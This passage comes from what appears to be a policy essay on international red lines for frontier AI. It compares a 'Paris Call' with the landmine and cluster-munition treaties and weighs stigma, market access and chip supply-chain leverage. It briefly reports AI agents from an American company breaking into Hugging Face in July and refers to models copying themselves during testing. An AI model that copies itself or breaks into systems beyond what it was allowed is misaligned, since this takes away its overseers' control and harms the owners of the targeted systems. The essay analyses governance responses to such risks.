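All of this could support a later ban. For instance, shared tests would help show whether a model can copy itself. But none of the reported commitments forbids anything, and the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). Norway's first text on cluster munitions, in February 2007, was also a short political declaration, but it named the weapon to be banned and committed its 46 supporters to concluding a binding treaty by 2008.

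The number of governments behind the Paris Call doubled to 18 within two weeks. These governments favour testing, whereas each new supporter of the Oslo process accepted a ban and would give up its weapons. A longer list of supporters could make red lines harder to add to the Paris Call, because governments and companies joined on the understanding that there were none. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways.

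Including companies is another departure from the earlier treaties. Governments did not ask mine manufacturers to sign the Ottawa treaty. AI evaluators need developers' cooperation to access the models, so including companies makes sense for a text about testing, but less sense for one meant to prohibit what some of those companies want to do.

Britain planned to make AI a main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. That would involve the United States and China, but the G20 also works by consensus, so a smaller group of states would be unlikely to use it to go ahead without the rest.

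### Why nobody led on general-purpose AI

The Ottawa and Oslo processes began after negotiations in the CCW had failed. Governments had spent months or years in those talks, had seen which states were blocking them, and could tell voters that they had tried. States had never attempted to negotiate red lines for general-purpose AI, so they had no failed talks to justify starting a separate process and no clear record of which states supported or opposed red lines.

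The early champions also had weapons of their own to give up. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines at home in 1995, two years before the treaty, and Britain helped settle the cluster-munition talks by agreeing to withdraw its stock. A government without a frontier AI developer cannot lead by example in that way. Schwab and colleagues treat even France and Canada as lacking one, because published estimates of training compute for models from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below the threshold the researchers use.

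These countries had mostly not led by example on testing. Among the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22% of the provisions were binding, and none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies that evaluate AI there had no power to act on what they found.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks such countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI within their borders instead of trying to restrain frontier developers. He believes the United States will not accept outside limits on its industry, and that enforcement of the EU's AI Act against frontier companies is politically fragile. He also thinks past attempts to regulate foreign technology companies succeeded because few people were paying attention, which is no longer true of AI.

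### What a treaty without the two leading countries would restrain

Many countries held landmines, whereas only two have frontier AI, and this is the usual objection to copying the Ottawa process. The difference is real, but campaigners estimated in 1999 that most of the world's stockpiled anti-personnel mines, more than 250 million in total, were also in two countries, China and Russia. Members of the treaty have destroyed about 55 million, roughly a fifth of that total.

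The landmine treaty still saved many lives, because the mines doing the damage were in the ground in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, all of which joined. Mines stockpiled in China were not hurting anyone. The treaty's effect depended on its members' share of the harm, which was much larger than their share of the stockpile.

How much a treaty could achieve with only some states as members depends on the red line. A ban on mass surveillance or social scoring would protect people in the countries that joined. An autonomous weapons treaty would restrain its members' armies and perhaps their arms exports. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch would achieve almost nothing unless nuclear powers joined it.

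A ban on self-copying models would also do very little to restrain frontier AI development if neither the United States nor China joined. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company, and a treaty among the 18 supporters of the Paris Call would not have bound that company. Supporters of going ahead without the two countries have three replies.

#### Stigma

A treaty can make conduct shameful even for countries that do not sign it. American restraint on landmines after 1997 is the best evidence of this, although the United States had begun to change its policy before then. AI companies may be more sensitive to shame than armies because they need customers and their engineers can easily find other jobs.

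Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of injured children, but nobody has an equivalent picture of a model copying itself, and a company can keep such an event secret. Stigma also seems to restrain states only while breaking the rule brings little advantage, as the shipments to Ukraine showed. It would do little to stop a government that believed the next model could win a war.

#### Market access

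A group of rich countries could refuse to let companies sell models that break a red line. As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit, $3 billion of it in those countries, and complying would cost $1 billion. The developer will comply there, because leaving would lose it the $3 billion.

The company will also comply elsewhere if keeping two versions would cost more than dropping the safeguard there would save. If dropping it for other customers would save $0.5 billion and a second version costs $0.1 billion, the company will sell two versions. If the second version needs another training run that costs $2 billion, it will sell everyone the safer one.

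Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about which case is more realistic. One side points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so strict rules in one market won't necessarily spread to other markets. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions expensive. I find the second view more convincing for red lines on behaviour, because a ban on dangerous abilities would usually require changes to the model.

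Neither side's argument about market access addresses harm from models that are not yet on sale. The July attack came from models still being tested, before customers could buy them. To cover such models, importing countries would have to make access depend on how a company behaves in its own laboratories, a much bigger demand than a safety test on a product. They would also have to expect American retaliation, and they would lose access to the best models if a company chose to leave their markets.

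#### The chip supply chain

A few countries outside the United States and China supply essential parts of the hardware for frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, South Korean companies produce much of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chipmaking chemicals. Together these suppliers could slow AI development in both leading countries. The Dutch government also published the September call for control of frontier AI and the text of the Paris Call.

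The Netherlands already restricts what ASML may sell to China, which shows that this kind of control works. But it introduced many of those restrictions under American pressure, and similar restrictions on the United States would be harder to impose, partly because ASML's machines contain American parts. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan could not normally join a UN treaty. Withholding new machines would take years to affect the supply of chips, although refusing to maintain existing ones would work faster.

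The suppliers are therefore more likely to bargain with this threat than to carry it out. They could offer the two leading countries a dependable supply in return for a specific promise, such as to allow outside tests for self-copying before release. They would first have to agree on what to ask for, which the Paris Call did not require them to do.
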